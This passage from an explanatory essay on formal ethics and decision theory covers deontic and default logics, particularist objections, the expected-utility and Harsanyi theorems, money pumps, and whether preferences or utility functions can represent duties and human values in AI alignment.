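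This is the closest formal counterpart of the idea that moral words let a thinker move from circumstances to oughts. Logic itself contributes little to that move. If G is empty, the output contains only logical truths, much as one would expect from the barrier theorems.

Another drawback of treating rules as pairs is that an obligation is then just something in the output, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it's unclear how to apply words like "not", "if" or "believes" to it. This brings back the Frege-Geach problem, since there is no obvious way to put "lying is wrong" inside an "if" clause.

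Chisholm's case is easy to write as pairs, each with a condition and an obligation. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (Steen, 2025) uses three rules: Jones must go to his neighbours whatever happens; if he goes, he must tell them he is coming; and if he doesn't go, he must not tell them. The input is that he doesn't go. The simplest operation returns "Jones goes" and "Jones doesn't tell", so he is obliged to go unannounced. The operation that feeds its outputs back in as inputs also uses "Jones goes" to conclude that he tells them. This contradicts "Jones doesn't tell", and the contradiction makes everything obligatory. Steen has also written software that computes such outputs.

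Makinson and van der Torre solve this by dropping just enough rules to make the output consistent with the facts. In Jones's case, they need to drop only the first rule, and the output is that he doesn't tell. This is sensible advice, but the output no longer includes his failure to help.

The result can also depend on how the rules are worded. Makinson and van der Torre discuss a cottage that should have neither a fence nor a dog, but should have both a fence and a warning sign if it does have a dog. The owner has a dog. If "neither a fence nor a dog" is one rule, it must be dropped, and the owner ought to put up a fence and a sign. If "no fence" and "no dog" are separate rules, only "no dog" must be dropped. "No fence" then conflicts with the rule requiring a fence and a sign, giving two rival outputs, one with a fence and one without. Ordinary logic treats the two wordings as equivalent,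 so it is odd that they lead to different duties.

They also ask whether any rule should be dropped if the owner could still give the dog away. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) follows Hansson in treating the input as settled, since nobody can undo what has already happened. That answer works for the train Jones missed, but not for the dog, because the owner can still change that situation.

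### When a second fact arrives

Jones's duties changed because he had broken one of them, but duties can also change when nobody has done anything wrong. In an example from Nair and Horty, you have arranged to meet Emma for lunch, so it seems you ought to meet her. On the way, you see your friend Max drowning in a canal. You can't both rescue him and get to lunch, so now it seems you ought to rescue him and not meet her.

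No valid argument can behave like this. If a conclusion follows from some premises, it still follows when we add more. A person who derived "I ought to meet Emma" from "people ought to keep their appointments" would have to say, on seeing Max, that her premise had been false all along. The philosopher John Horty lets her keep the rule, by treating it as a default, which supports its conclusion only as long as nothing defeats it. (He adapted the idea from a logic that computer scientists use for reasoning about what is normally the case.)

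Horty's theory starts with background facts, default rules, and a priority ordering of the rules. A rule applies if its premise follows from the facts, either alone or together with the conclusions of other rules already in use. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) defines an applicable rule as defeated if another applicable rule has higher priority and a conclusion that contradicts its own, given the facts. An ideal reasoner uses as many undefeated rules as she can without contradicting herself, and she ought to do whatever follows.

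For the lunch, we need two rules:

- If you have arranged to meet someone, meet them.
- If someone is drowning, rescue them. (This rule has higher priority.)

At first the facts are that you have arranged to meet Emma and that you can't both meet her and rescue Max. Only the first rule applies, so you ought to meet Emma. When you add the fact that Max is drowning, the second rule applies too. Its conclusion, that you rescue Max, contradicts the conclusion that you meet Emma, because you can't do both. The second rule therefore defeats the first, and you ought to rescue Max. You have withdrawn a conclusion without giving up any fact or rule.

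The method also handles conflicts in which neither duty overrides the other. Suppose you have promised one friend to meet Sam for a drink and another friend not to. According to Nair and Horty, two principles that look harmless then imply that you ought to throw Sam into a canal. You ought to meet him, so, as with Ross's letter, you ought to meet him or throw him into a canal. You also ought not to meet him. Together, these imply that you ought to throw him into a canal. With defaults of equal priority, you instead get two separate sets of conclusions, one in which you meet Sam and one in which you don't, and neither includes a duty to throw him into a canal. Horty considers counting something as a duty if it is in at least one set, or only if it is in all of them. On the first option, you have two duties and can't fulfil both, while on the second, neither promise gives you a duty to do what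 you promised.

Sometimes the rules themselves suggest the priority ordering. In an example from *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025), you ought not to kill Fido if he is a dog, but you ought to kill him if he is a dog who is attacking a child. The second rule covers a narrower set of cases, and it would be pointless if the first always prevailed. But appointments and drownings are not special cases of each other, so ordering those rules takes a moral judgement made outside the logic. The ordering ranks rules rather than outcomes, and it can leave some pairs unranked, which a preference ordering with a utility function cannot. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a more elaborate version, in which the priorities are themselves conclusions of default rules and can vary with the context.

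Nair and Horty think that treating priorities as weights, so that the drowning outweighs the lunch, can't explain every exception. Their example is about belief. Eric tells you that Tweety is a bird, and Rachael tells you that Eric can't tell birds from other things. Rachael has removed the reason Eric gave you, without giving you any reason to think that Tweety isn't a bird. Moral reasons can disappear in the same way. If Emma rings to call off lunch, you no longer have a reason to go, even though nothing has outweighed it.

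### Reasons that change sides

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, a particularist, thinks this happens throughout morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) cites his 1993 work for powerful arguments against the claim that a moral principle lies behind every moral truth. In one of his examples, which is close to Ann's, I borrow a book from you and then discover that you stole it from the library. Normally, the fact that I borrowed it from you is a reason to give it back to you. Dancy says that here it is no reason at all, rather than a weaker reason than usual or one that the library's claim outweighs.

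Other features seem to count in favour of some acts and against others. People's enjoyment is a reason for an outing, but the crowd's enjoyment seems to be a reason against a public execution. If any feature can reverse in this way, a rule such as "other things being equal, do what gives people pleasure" is wrong even as a default, since it implies that the crowd's pleasure is at least some reason for the execution.

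One reply is that these examples misdescribe the reason. I have a reason to return a book to someone who had the right to lend it, and that reason always counts in favor of returning it. Dancy distinguishes a reason from the conditions that allow it to be one, and he would call your owning the book a condition. His distinction may describe better how reasons work, but it makes little difference to whether anyone can write the rule down, since a rule can mention conditions as well as reasons.

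Horty's reply in *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) accepts that features can change sides. He adds rules that remove other rules from consideration. For the stolen book we could have three:

- If you borrowed something from someone, return it to them.
- If that person stole it, disregard the first rule.
- If someone stole it from a library, return it to the library.

As Dancy says, when I learn about the theft, the fact that I borrowed the book from you stops being a reason to return it to you. But all three rules are general and apply to everybody's books. This seems to be a decisive answer to the argument that morality has no principles because reasons vary with context.

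If any feature could be a reason in the right context, as particularists hold, cruelty seems to have no more to do with morality than the colour of someone's shoelaces. Some have answered that cruelty is a default reason, meaning that it counts unless something in the context prevents it, whereas shoelace colour counts only if something in the context makes it relevant. McKeever and Ridge (2007), in *Turning on Default Reasons*, argue that this distinction is either implausible or too weak to help, and that it would be better to give up particularism. Väyrynen (2004), in *Particularism and Default Reasons*, argues that people who believe in moral principles can use default reasons too, so these reasons don't favour particularism.

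A particularist can still say that the list of exceptions has no end. Perhaps the library was about to burn the book, or you stole it to save someone's life. Each new case needs another rule, as when Hare's learner driver had to add an exception for emergencies, and nobody has produced a complete list for even one duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also expresses doubt that priority rules could cover every contingency. But a short rule can generate an endless list of exceptions. We recognise the exception for stolen books at once, without having learned it, probably because we know what returning things is for, as Kovesi said of "murder". If so, we could codify the point of the practice, but working out what serves that point in a new case doesn't look much like deduction.

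### Deriving a conclusion that may not last

A default theory still has an exact logic. Anyone can check which conclusions follow from the given facts, rules and priorities, and that result never has to be withdrawn. After you see Max, it is still true that the earlier facts, taken alone, supported going to lunch. You withdraw the conclusion that you ought to go, because it also assumed that no further fact mattered. The phrase "other things are equal" stated the same assumption in Searle's derivation. Logic cannot establish that nothing else matters, so a person who acts on a default has to judge when she has looked hard enough for other relevant facts.

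Withdrawing conclusions is also different from the dependence on order that worried Dai. In the lunch case, the order in which you learn about the appointment and about Max makes no difference, because the conclusion depends only on the whole set of facts. To that extent "ought" can still be a function from circumstances to verdicts, as Yudkowsky proposed. In the case of Sam, the same circumstances lead to two sets of conclusions, so "ought" isn't quite a function unless we add a way of choosing between them.

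You may also have to withdraw conclusions when you reason from a utility function instead of rules. Before you reached the canal, going to lunch may well have had the highest expected utility of all your options. Once you saw Max, it no longer did, although your utility function hadn't changed.

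## What the utility theorems prove and what they assume

Explaining the abandoned lunch by expected utility takes it for granted that you have a utility function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved exactly when a person has one. Their theorem is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery is any set of outcomes with a probability for each, so a certain outcome counts as one too. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out the theorem's four conditions. Two of them are completeness and transitivity, which the traveller's ranking of three cities met and which now have to hold for all lotteries, ties included. The other two are new:

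- Independence: if a person prefers A to B, she also prefers "A with some probability, otherwise C" to "B with the same probability, otherwise C".
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, there is some gamble between A and C that she prefers to B, and another that she likes less than B.

Preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some utility function always gives the preferred lottery the higher expected utility. If u is one such function, the others are au + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number, so only the unit and the zero are arbitrary, as they were for the three cities.

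The traveller liked Bangkok exactly as much as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise, so its utility was 3/4 on a scale from 0 for Amsterdam to 1 for Cardiff. Suppose she likes Dublin exactly as much as a 1/4 chance of Cardiff, so that its utility is 1/4. Without asking her anything more, we can work out how much she likes a coin toss between Bangkok and Dublin:

1. She likes Bangkok exactly as much as its lottery, and Dublin exactly as much as its own. By independence, we can put the lotteries in place of the cities without making the coin toss any better or worse for her.
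2. The only possible prizes are now Cardiff and Amsterdam. Her chance of Cardiff is (1/2 × 3/4) + (1/2 × 1/4) = 1/2.
3. So the coin toss has a utility of 1/2, which is also the average of 3/4 and 1/4.

*Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) gives the general version of this argument. The averaging in "expected utility" follows from the laws of probability once a person is willing to swap things she likes equally, so it isn't a guess about psychology. The scale can also extend beyond its original ends. If she likes Rome even more than Cardiff, and is indifferent between Cardiff and a gamble with a 4/5 chance of Rome and a 1/5 chance of Amsterdam, Rome's utility is 5/4.

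The theorem doesn't show that anyone's preferences meet the conditions, or that they should. Those claims need separate arguments, which are much stronger for some conditions than for others.

### A ranking that no utility function fits

Suppose someone cares about justice and pleasure, and can measure each on a continuous scale. She always prefers the more just of two outcomes, however small the difference, and considers pleasure only to break ties. Justice then has lexical priority over pleasure. Her ranking is complete and transitive, but Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no utility function can represent a ranking like this, even if we ignore risk.

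Write (j, p) for an outcome with justice j and pleasure p, and suppose that some function u did represent her ranking.

1. For every level of justice j, she prefers (j, 1) to (j, 0), so u(j, 1) is higher than u(j, 0). Between any two different numbers there is a fraction. Pick one between these two and call it the fraction for j.
2. If k is a higher level of justice than j, she prefers (k, 0) to (j, 1). Both numbers for k are therefore above both numbers for j, and the two levels have different fractions.
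3. So every level of justice has a fraction of its own. But there are as many levels of justice as real numbers, and Georg Cantor proved that there aren't enough fractions to give each real number a different one. So u can't exist.

If justice came only in whole units, and pleasure ranged from 0 up to but not including 1, the sum j + p would represent her ranking of outcomes, but its expected value would not predict her choices between gambles. Suppose she can have one unit of justice with a little pleasure for certain, or take a gamble that offers one unit of justice with a lot of pleasure but carries a one-in-a-billion risk of no justice. She would refuse the gamble however small the risk, which violates continuity. To describe her preferences, we would need two numbers for each lottery, its expected justice and its expected pleasure, and we would compare expected pleasure only when expected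 justice was tied.

Defenders of continuity point out that people who call human life priceless will still drive across town for a better dinner, despite a small risk of killing somebody. This is good evidence that most people don't give life lexical priority over pleasure, but it doesn't show that doing so would be a mistake. Some moral theories seem to require such priorities.

### The dean and the three contracts

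The usual argument for transitivity is that people who violate it will pay to end up where they started. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives an example set in 1955, in which a dean has offered you a full professorship at $5,000 a year. You prefer an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays much more. But you prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, because the extra prestige costs only a little money, and you prefer the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. So you bribe the dean $20 each time to switch you from full to assistant, then to associate, then back to full. You end up with your original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

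If you know which swaps are coming, you can see that the third would return you to the full professorship with less money, so you stop after the first and stay an assistant professor. Gustafsson therefore describes a dean who asks for money at the start. While you still hold the full professorship, he offers to leave you alone for $20. If you refuse, he will offer to swap your position for the associate professorship, and if you refuse that, for the assistant professorship.

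Looking ahead no longer keeps you from losing money. You would accept the assistant professorship if you reached that offer, so the offer before it is in effect a choice between associate and assistant, and you would choose associate. The opening offer is then a choice between being an associate professor and being a full professor who has paid $20. As long as $20 is small enough, you prefer the latter, so you pay. You could have kept the same contract without paying by refusing every offer.

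Few people will ever meet such a dean, but Gustafsson thinks that whether your preferences are rational shouldn't depend on whom you meet. This seems right if the aim is to find out what is wrong with the preferences, but it doesn't address whether cyclic preferences do people much harm in practice.

A person can also deny that her preferences are cyclic. Suppose she prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home when she could go mountaineering would be cowardly. Her preferences are transitive if "staying at home like a coward" is a different outcome from "staying at home". With enough of these distinctions, nobody would ever violate transitivity, since the dean's victim could also say that a full professorship is a different job when an assistant professorship is on offer. Gustafsson allows us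 to separate two outcomes only if it is rational to care about the difference between them. Some restriction like this seems necessary, but then we can't apply even transitivity, which looks purely formal, without judging what it is rational to care about.

Gustafsson also constructs money pumps for completeness and independence, but for continuity he finds only something close to a money pump. The person who puts justice first is therefore harder to exploit than the professor.

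### Gaps in a person's preferences

Completeness fails when someone neither prefers one of two things nor is indifferent between them. Thornley gives a test for telling this apart from indifference. If you are indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to either pot makes you prefer that pot. Suppose you can't say whether you would rather have a Fabergé egg or your long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg probably won't settle it. If it doesn't, you weren't indifferent, so your preferences are incomplete.

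Robert Aumann thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the conditions, and in 1962 he proved a weaker theorem without it. Given suitable versions of the other conditions, there is still a utility function that gives the preferred lottery the higher expected utility whenever a person prefers one lottery to another. But we can't infer her preferences from the function, because it may well give the egg a higher number than the album even though she has no preference between them.

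Later theorists avoided this by using a set of utility functions. A person prefers one option to another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. Two functions are enough for the egg and the album:

| Option | Function 1 | Function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Egg | 10 | 6 |
| Egg and a dollar | 11 | 7 |
| Album | 6 | 10 |

Both functions rank the egg and a dollar above the egg alone, so she prefers the egg and a dollar. They rank the album differently relative to both of these options, so she has no preference between the album and either one. The two functions could represent two ways of weighing money against memories, neither of which she rejects. This describes hard choices better than a single function does, but doesn't help her make them.

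Thornley examined the "coherence theorems" cited in discussions of AI safety and found that none of them proves the common claim that any agent who doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse by its own preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has nothing to do with exploitation. The complete class theorem does concern strategies that are worse than an available alternative, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

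Gaps do allow a money pump, but it is easy to escape. Suppose you own the egg and a dollar. Somebody offers to trade you the album for both, and then offers the egg alone for the album. You could accept both offers, since neither goes against your preferences, and you would have lost a dollar. But your preferences don't require you to accept. Thornley suggests never choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. Under that policy, once you had traded the egg and the dollar for the album, you would keep the album. This never makes you act against a preference, because you had none between the album and the egg.

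Some critics replied that avoiding exploitation with this policy completes your preferences after all. If you always choose the album over the egg from now on, they argued, you behave exactly like someone who prefers the album. But your choice under the policy depends on what you turned down earlier. If you had turned down the album plus a dollar, you would have to choose the egg over the album, so no single ranking of the two predicts your choice in both cases.

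Gustafsson has a more elaborate money pump that doesn't depend on luck. You own the album, and a dealer plans to make up to four offers, stopping as soon as you accept one:

1. You pay him $1 to go away.
2. You pay him $2 to go away.
3. He gives you the egg for the album.
4. He gives you a slightly scratched egg for the album.

You might accept or refuse the fourth offer. So if you refuse the third, you might end up with the scratched egg, which is worse than the perfect one, and you can't get anything you prefer to the perfect one. A cautious person would therefore accept the third offer. This means that at the second offer you are choosing between the egg and the album less $2, and you might choose either. So if you refuse the first offer, you might end up with the album less $2, and you can't get anything you prefer to the album less $1. You therefore accept the first offer and pay the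 dollar, although you could have kept the album without paying anything.

Thornley's policy avoids this pump as well. Once you have refused the perfect egg, you would never accept the scratched one, so refusing every offer carries no risk. Gustafsson objects that a rational choice depends only on what you can still get, and that the perfect egg is by then a sunk cost. That is a good objection to someone who sits through a terrible play because the ticket was expensive, since she is acting against her present preferences. It is less convincing here, because the earlier refusal only settles a choice that your preferences leave open. Completeness therefore looks more like a convenient assumption than a requirement of reason. This also weakens Gustafsson's arguments for full transitivity, independence and continuity, which rely on completeness, though not his argument against cycles, which doesn't.

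### What the numbers are attached to

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory assigns utilities to final outcomes, each of which includes everything the person cares about. Nobody can think about an outcome described that fully. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) criticises a strict version of this idea, in which a utility function computes a number from a complete physical description of the universe.

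In his main example, you gain 10 units of utility if you ever press a certain button and lose 10 if you never do. This preference is easy to understand, but suppose a computer has to work out the utility of a universe from an endless record of days, with a 1 for the day you press the button and a 0 for every other day. If you never press the button, the computer keeps looking for a 1 and never returns an answer.

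Demski prefers a theory from the 1960s by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, which gives utilities to propositions. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, illustrates it with the proposition "I have a refreshing swim with friends". The swimmer may or may not get cramp. Suppose the chance of cramp is 1 in 20, and the swim has a utility of 10 without cramp and −50 with it:

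Utility of the swim = (19/20 × 10) + (1/20 × −50) = 7

The −50 is itself an average, because a swimmer with cramp may or may not drown, and we could keep dividing the possibilities without ever reaching a final outcome. Likewise, someone with the button needs only a probability that she will ever press it, and she can revise that probability every day.

This is closer to how people think about what matters to them. Somebody can judge that keeping a promise would be good without having a view on every possible universe in which she keeps it. The drawback is that values can no longer be cleanly separated from beliefs, since the utility of the swim falls if the swimmer learns that cramp is common.

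In a review published with Demski's post, the reviewer agreed that defining values over physics is a real problem, particularly when our understanding of physics changes, but doubted that we need utility functions no computer could evaluate. The reviewer also pointed out that the theory doesn't specify a language for stating its propositions. Demski's title suggests a more radical conclusion than his argument supports. He still scores what might happen and averages the scores, weighted by probability, and drops only the requirement that the scores start from complete worlds.

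### Harsanyi's derivation

The theorems so far concern one person's preferences. In 1955 Harsanyi used the same conditions to derive a conclusion about morality. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version there are three premises:

1. For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions.
2. The moral ranking, by how good lotteries are overall, meets them too.
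3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. (Economists call this the Pareto condition.)

It follows that the moral ranking has a utility function that is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. To see why, suppose we divide fruit between two people, Cara and Dev. Both rank a banana best, with a utility of 1, and a coconut worst, with a utility of 0. An apple has a utility of 0.6 for Cara, and a strawberry has a utility of 0.8 for Dev. Suppose also that on the moral scale a banana each scores 1, a coconut each scores 0, and a banana for either person with a coconut for the other scores 0.5. How good is it on this scale if Cara gets an apple and Dev gets a strawberry?

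1. An apple is as good for Cara as a 0.6 chance of a banana and otherwise a coconut. If Dev gets a coconut whatever happens, the Pareto condition makes these equally good overall. So an apple for Cara and a coconut for Dev scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.
2. By the same reasoning, a coconut for Cara and a strawberry for Dev scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.
3. Now compare two coin tosses. In the shared toss, heads gives Cara an apple and Dev a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the split toss, heads gives Cara an apple and Dev a coconut, and tails gives Cara a coconut and Dev a strawberry. Each person has the same chances in both tosses, so the tosses are equally good overall.
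4. The split toss scores the average of 0.3 and 0.4, which is 0.35. The shared toss scores half of what we are looking for. So the apple and the strawberry together score 0.7, which is (0.5 × 0.6) + (0.5 × 0.8).

This is a valid derivation of a substantial moral conclusion. It is consistent with Hume's Law because two of its premises are already about what is good overall. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise, and people have found reasons to reject each of the moral premises.

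An egalitarian will reject the third step. In the shared toss, Cara and Dev either both do well or both do badly, while the split toss always leaves one of them with a coconut and the other with something better. If inequality is bad in itself, the shared toss is better, even though it isn't better for either of them beforehand. Harsanyi's conclusion gives no weight to equality between people because the Pareto condition already rules out doing so.

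Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to applying independence to the moral ranking. Suppose two patients have equal claims to one kidney, and giving it to either would be equally good. Independence implies that tossing a coin is no better than just giving it to one of them, but the coin seems fairer. Harsanyi's defenders can answer that losing without a chance is a worse outcome than losing a fair toss. This is the same distinction as the mountaineer's. To keep the Pareto condition, they must also say that the unfairness is bad for the patient who loses.

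The Pareto condition is also doubtful when people have different beliefs. Suppose two heirs would both rather let tomorrow's weather decide who gets a house than share it, because one is almost certain it will rain and the other is almost certain it won't. If we go by their preferences, the gamble is better for both, but only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the weather. Broome shows that, under some fairly strong assumptions, a social ranking can't satisfy both expected utility theory and the Pareto condition unless everyone agrees on the probabilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk avoid this problem by ranking lotteries by how good they really are for people, but then the moral ranking is no longer derived from what people prefer.

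### Whether the sum is a sum of welfare

Harsanyi's theorem adds up utilities, but Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that utility may be a different quantity from the welfare utilitarians want to add up. John Weymark later developed the objection. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of her welfare. If two people have 5 units of welfare each, their utilities add up to about 4.5. If one has 10 units and the other has none, their utilities add up to about 3.2. Ranking the distributions by total utility therefore favours the equal one, while a utilitarian is indifferent because total welfare is 10 units either way.

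What the theorem supports in this case is the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Broome, in *Modern utilitarianism*, writes the two views as formulas, where G is overall goodness, g₁, g₂ and so on are people's welfare, and f is a function that rises ever more slowly:

Utilitarianism: G = g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + …

Priority view: G = f(g₁) + f(g₂) + f(g₃) + …

Both have the form that Harsanyi derived. To reach utilitarianism, he also needs the premise that a lottery is better for someone exactly when it gives her more expected welfare. This premise is hard to believe at first, because it implies that an even chance of doubling your welfare or losing all of it is as good for you as keeping what you have.

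Broome replies that we may have no independent idea of amounts of welfare. We can often tell that one life is better for someone than another, but hardly ever that it is exactly twice as good. If we have no independent idea of these amounts, we can use utilities to define them, which makes the extra premise true by definition. In his example of a person whose good consists of hours of philosophical thought, utility can differ from the amount of good, but only because hours already provide a measure of it.

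In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi in a similar way by comparing welfare to the size of boxes. Everyone can tell which of two cubic boxes is bigger, but "twice as big" has no definite meaning until someone chooses whether it refers to width, the area of a side or volume. She thinks "welfare" was indefinite in the same way before the 1940s, so Harsanyi was making the word more precise when he identified welfare with utility, not confusing the two.

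Other ways to measure welfare have their own assumptions. We could ask how many years in poor health are as good as one year in good health, but this assumes that an extra year is worth the same however long someone has already lived. We could count the smallest differences in pleasure that people can notice, but this assumes that only pleasure matters. So Greaves is probably right that there was no exact scale of welfare that Harsanyi could have gotten wrong.

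If we accept her defence, though, "maximise total welfare" no longer means quite what critics of utilitarianism rejected. Someone who wants to give priority to the worse off can agree that we should maximise the total but dispute the scale used to measure welfare. They would say that people ought to be cautious about risks to their own welfare, which makes losses count for more when someone is already badly off. Harsanyi's theorem therefore ties the value of avoiding inequality to the value of avoiding risk, but doesn't settle how much either is worth.

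The theorem also can't show by itself that everyone counts equally, because each person's utility scale has an arbitrary unit. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add the principle that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. This gives everyone the same weight, but it also implies that everyone's utility depends on welfare in the same way, so the same degree of caution must be right for everybody. They call this incredible, and it does seem unlikely that a gamble that is good for a daring person must be equally good for a timid one.

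### Whether preferences can stand for values

All these results start with a ranking, and some critics think a ranking already leaves out most of what we want to know about a person's values. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise an assumption they find throughout research on making AI systems act on human values, namely that preferences represent those values adequately. They argue that people construct their preferences out of reasons and evaluative concepts, so that someone may prefer not to play a practical joke because it would be cruel. A utility function records that preference but not the reason for it. They also think that people sometimes have values they can't, or won't, weigh on a common scale, which produces the kind of gap in the ranking that Aumann studied.

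Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, add that preferences reflect other things besides values. A person who puts her career before her relationships may be ambitious or giving in to pressure from her family, and her choices look the same either way. Someone who scrolls through social media for hours may be enjoying it or addicted. Preferences also leave out people's reasons. If one group ranks free speech above protection from harmful speech and another does the reverse, the disagreement looks like a difference in taste, although each group has arguments that the other could answer.

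Economists and philosophers have tried to repair the model by leaving out choices influenced by addiction, using the preferences people would have with full information, or consulting people's preferences about their own preferences. Edelman and colleagues reply that each repair depends on a judgement from outside the model, such as which influences distort a choice or how much information is enough. They propose "thick models of value", which would represent why people care about something and how their values support one another, but they acknowledge this work is still mostly theoretical.

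In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. The sample probably exaggerates the pattern, because they looked for papers that cited four well-known ones, all of which trained AI systems on human preferences. Even so, the review shows that a good deal of research treats "what people value" and "what people choose" as interchangeable without arguing for it.

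The best defence of utility functions is that they summarise a person's conclusions after she has thought about cruelty, honesty and everything else that matters to her, and were never meant to explain her values. The theorems don't require preferences to be selfish or unreflective, or to come from what people click on. However rich her account of her values, she still has to act when they conflict and she doesn't know what will happen. If she can compare all her options and accepts the theorems' other conditions, her decisions will fit a utility function even if she has never heard of one. Separating values from addictions takes judgement, but this isn't a special weakness of utility functions, because a thick model of value needs the same judgement to decide what goes into it.

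This answers the charge that utility functions are too crude to represent what people care about, provided their preferences have no gaps or lexical priorities. It doesn't fully answer the complaint about reasons. Suppose one person avoids lying because lies destroy trust, and another because she thinks lying is wrong in itself. They may rank every ordinary case the same way and differ only over a lie that nobody could discover. If their utility functions covered all possible cases, the functions would differ. But we know a real person's preferences in only a limited number of cases, so to predict what they would think of the secret lie, we need to know why they object to other lies.

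## Whether duties, rights and virtues can be written as a utility function

On a traditional picture of morality, being good means restraining your desires. A woman finds a wallet in the street, wants to keep the money, and needs willpower to hand it in. Her wants might fit a utility function, but her duties would be a separate constraint on them. Someone who models values with utility functions can answer that she also wants to be honest. On this view, her honesty, her liking for money and her taste in food all contribute to a single score, and she does whatever scores highest. Most moral choices then take no more willpower than picking a £10 note over a £5 note, and a choice feels hard only when the scores are close.

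This seems right about most of the harm people don't do, since hardly anyone has to struggle not to rob the neighbours. It explains temptation less well. Choosing which of two friends to take to a concert may be as hard as the choice facing the woman with the wallet, but neither friend feels like a temptation one ought to resist. A single total can show how close two options are, but not whether one of them is a temptation.

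Fitting a utility function to someone's behaviour is also too easy. A function that assigns 1 to whatever she does at each moment and 0 to everything else is maximised whether she is a saint or a thief, and the same method works for a stone rolling downhill. Such a function can't be used to predict what she will do tomorrow. A harder test is to find a utility function that matches a moral theory's implications for every choice, including those nobody has faced yet.

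### One broken promise or two

Consequentializing a moral theory means ranking outcomes so that the acts the theory permits are always the ones with the best outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, philosophers now usually define an act's outcome as everything that would be true if someone did it, including the act itself. An outcome can then be worse because it contains a broken promise, even if nobody suffers. Suppose a theory holds that people must do what God wills, and that God wills them to keep the Ten Commandments. To consequentialize it, we rank every outcome in which the person choosing keeps the commandments above every outcome in which she breaks one. The same acts are wrong under the new theory, but they are wrong because their outcomes rank lower, rather than because they go against God's will.

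The same article describes a case that needs more than this. Abe has made a promise. If he keeps it, two strangers, Bert and Carl, will each break a promise of their own, and if he breaks it, they will keep theirs. The three promises are equally important. Most people think Abe should keep his promise.

Suppose a utility function subtracts 10 points for each broken promise. Abe then scores higher by breaking his promise, which loses 10 points, than by keeping it, which leads to two broken promises and loses 20. A larger penalty doesn't change this, because two broken promises always lose more points than one. At 1,000 points each, Abe has an even stronger case for breaking his.

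In the early 1980s Sen proposed a score that depends on who is doing the evaluating, and James Dreier and Douglas Portmore later used the idea to consequentialize a wide range of theories. Here a person's own broken promise costs 30 points and anyone else's costs 10:

| Outcome | Impartial score | Abe's score | Bert's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abe breaks his promise; Bert and Carl keep theirs | −10 | −30 | −10 |
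| Abe keeps his promise; Bert and Carl break theirs | −20 | −20 | −40 |

Abe now scores higher by keeping his promise. With these numbers he should still break it to prevent four strangers from breaking theirs, which some people will find reasonable. Anyone who thinks he should keep it no matter how many strangers would break theirs has to give Abe's promise lexical priority over the strangers' promises.

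Abe's score gives a different result if all the promises are his. Suppose keeping today's promise would leave him so tired that he would break two others tomorrow. Breaking today's promise loses him 30 points and keeping it loses him 60, so by this score he should break it. That may be the right answer for promises, but it seems wrong for killing. Someone who poisoned two people this morning must not kill a passer-by this afternoon to save them with the passer-by's organs, even though she will have killed two people if she doesn't and only one if she does.

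*Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes scores that are relative to a time as well as to a person, and these can handle the poisoner's case. If what she is doing now counts three times as much as what she does at other times, killing the passer-by scores −90 and letting the poison work scores −60. But under the same rule, Abe today scores breaking today's promise at −90 and breaking tomorrow's two at −60, so he keeps today's. Tomorrow he will score breaking the one promise at −30 and breaking the two at −180, and will wish he had broken the one. No utility function that stays the same from one day to the next can produce both rankings.

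Relativity to a person causes much less trouble. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility functions each belonged to one person, so Abe's column in the table is an ordinary utility function that describes his values. Consequentialists give up more by accepting this relativity. Their view appealed partly because it seemed that bringing about the best outcome can't be wrong, and Abe brings about an outcome that is worse from everyone's point of view but his own. Portmore instead proposes that it can't be wrong to bring about the outcome you have most reason to prefer. A parent has good reason to prefer her own child's safety to another child's, even if rescuing the other child would be slightly better for the world.

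### Which theories have a ranking

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, set out to find theories that nobody could consequentialize. He treats a choice as a finite set of possible worlds, one for each available act, and a moral theory as a rule that picks out the right ones. The theory is consequentialist if exactly one complete and transitive ranking of worlds puts the right ones at the top of every choice. He proved that a theory passes this test if and only if it meets three conditions:

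- Agent neutrality: if two people can choose from the same worlds, the same worlds are right for both.
- No moral dilemmas: every choice includes at least one right world.
- Dominance: if X is right and Y is wrong in one choice, Y is wrong in every choice that also includes X.

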